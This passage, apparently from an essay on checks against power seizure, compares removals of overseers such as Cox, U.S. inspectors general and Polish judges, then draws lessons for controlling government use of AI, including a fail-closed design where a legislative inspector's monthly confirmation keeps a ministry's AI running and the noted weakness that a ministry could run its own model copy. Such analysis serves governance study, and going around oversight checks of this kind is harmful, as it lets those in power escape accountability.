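Cox's dismissal is the best example of an overseer's removal acting as a signal. The attorney general and his deputy both left their posts rather than dismiss him, and the public reaction forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, and to promise not to remove Jaworski without broad support from leaders in Congress. Jaworski won the court case that required Nixon to hand over his tapes, and Nixon resigned in August 1974.

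The 2025 dismissals were just as easy to see. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. But his own party controlled Congress, and most of its members did not push for the inspectors' return. The judge, Ana Reyes, pointed out that the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later, so the law could at most delay their removal.

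The same court handled the Polish and Hungarian cases, and the main difference was how quickly it acted. In October 2018, about three and a half months after the Polish judges' retirements took effect, the court ordered Poland to reinstate them while the case continued, and Poland did. The Hungarian ruling came more than two years after the commissioner had lost his job. By then, someone else was doing similar work at a new agency. Hungary paid compensation, but this didn't restore the oversight he would have provided in those years.

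These few cases can't show how often removed overseers return. They also come from countries where elections continued and governments mostly obeyed courts. A government in the middle of seizing power might ignore a foreign court's order, as Venezuela's government did when international courts ruled against it. The Polish case gives reason to hope that such orders can work before then, while a government still wants the money and other benefits of EU membership.

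### Which designs held up

Controls held up best when several people could refuse separately and each had something to lose by giving in. This helps explain the success of rival armed forces, the Soviet commanders' agreement in 1991 and the resignations over Cox. How many can refuse matters less than whether the plotter needs all of them. A president who needs only one of five AI suppliers can choose the most compliant, but one who needs the consent of both chambers of a legislature has to persuade both.

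Outside enforcement helped when the enforcer could act quickly and the government still wanted something from the enforcer. Both conditions held for Poland's judges. American courts are independent of the president too, but they often defer to him on security. In April 2026, the appeals court declined to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, weighing a fairly limited financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the supply of AI during a war. A head of government plotting to seize power would therefore have good reason to describe AI controls as a security matter.

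Disclosure worked badly when it depended on the person it was meant to expose. The president had to notify Congress about the inspectors general and didn't, and Anthropic would have learned of a prohibited use only if someone had told it. A better design would borrow from OpenAI's halt system and fail closed. For example, an inspector chosen by the legislature could confirm each month that they still have full access to a ministry's AI system, and the system would stop working if the confirmation didn't arrive. This would work only if the ministry couldn't run its own copy of the model without the check. Applying it to weapons that a country needs in an emergency would also be dangerous, so lawmakers might limit it to systems used domestically.

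Restriction did concentrate power in most of these cases. Nuclear custody moved the decision to launch from thousands of officers to one person, whom nobody had the authority to overrule. The restricted AI releases let a few company leaders choose who could use some of the strongest tools for attacking computer systems. That power has been fairly short-lived so far, because the leading companies were within months of one another in mid-2026. It would last longer if licensing rules or a growing lead kept competitors from catching up.
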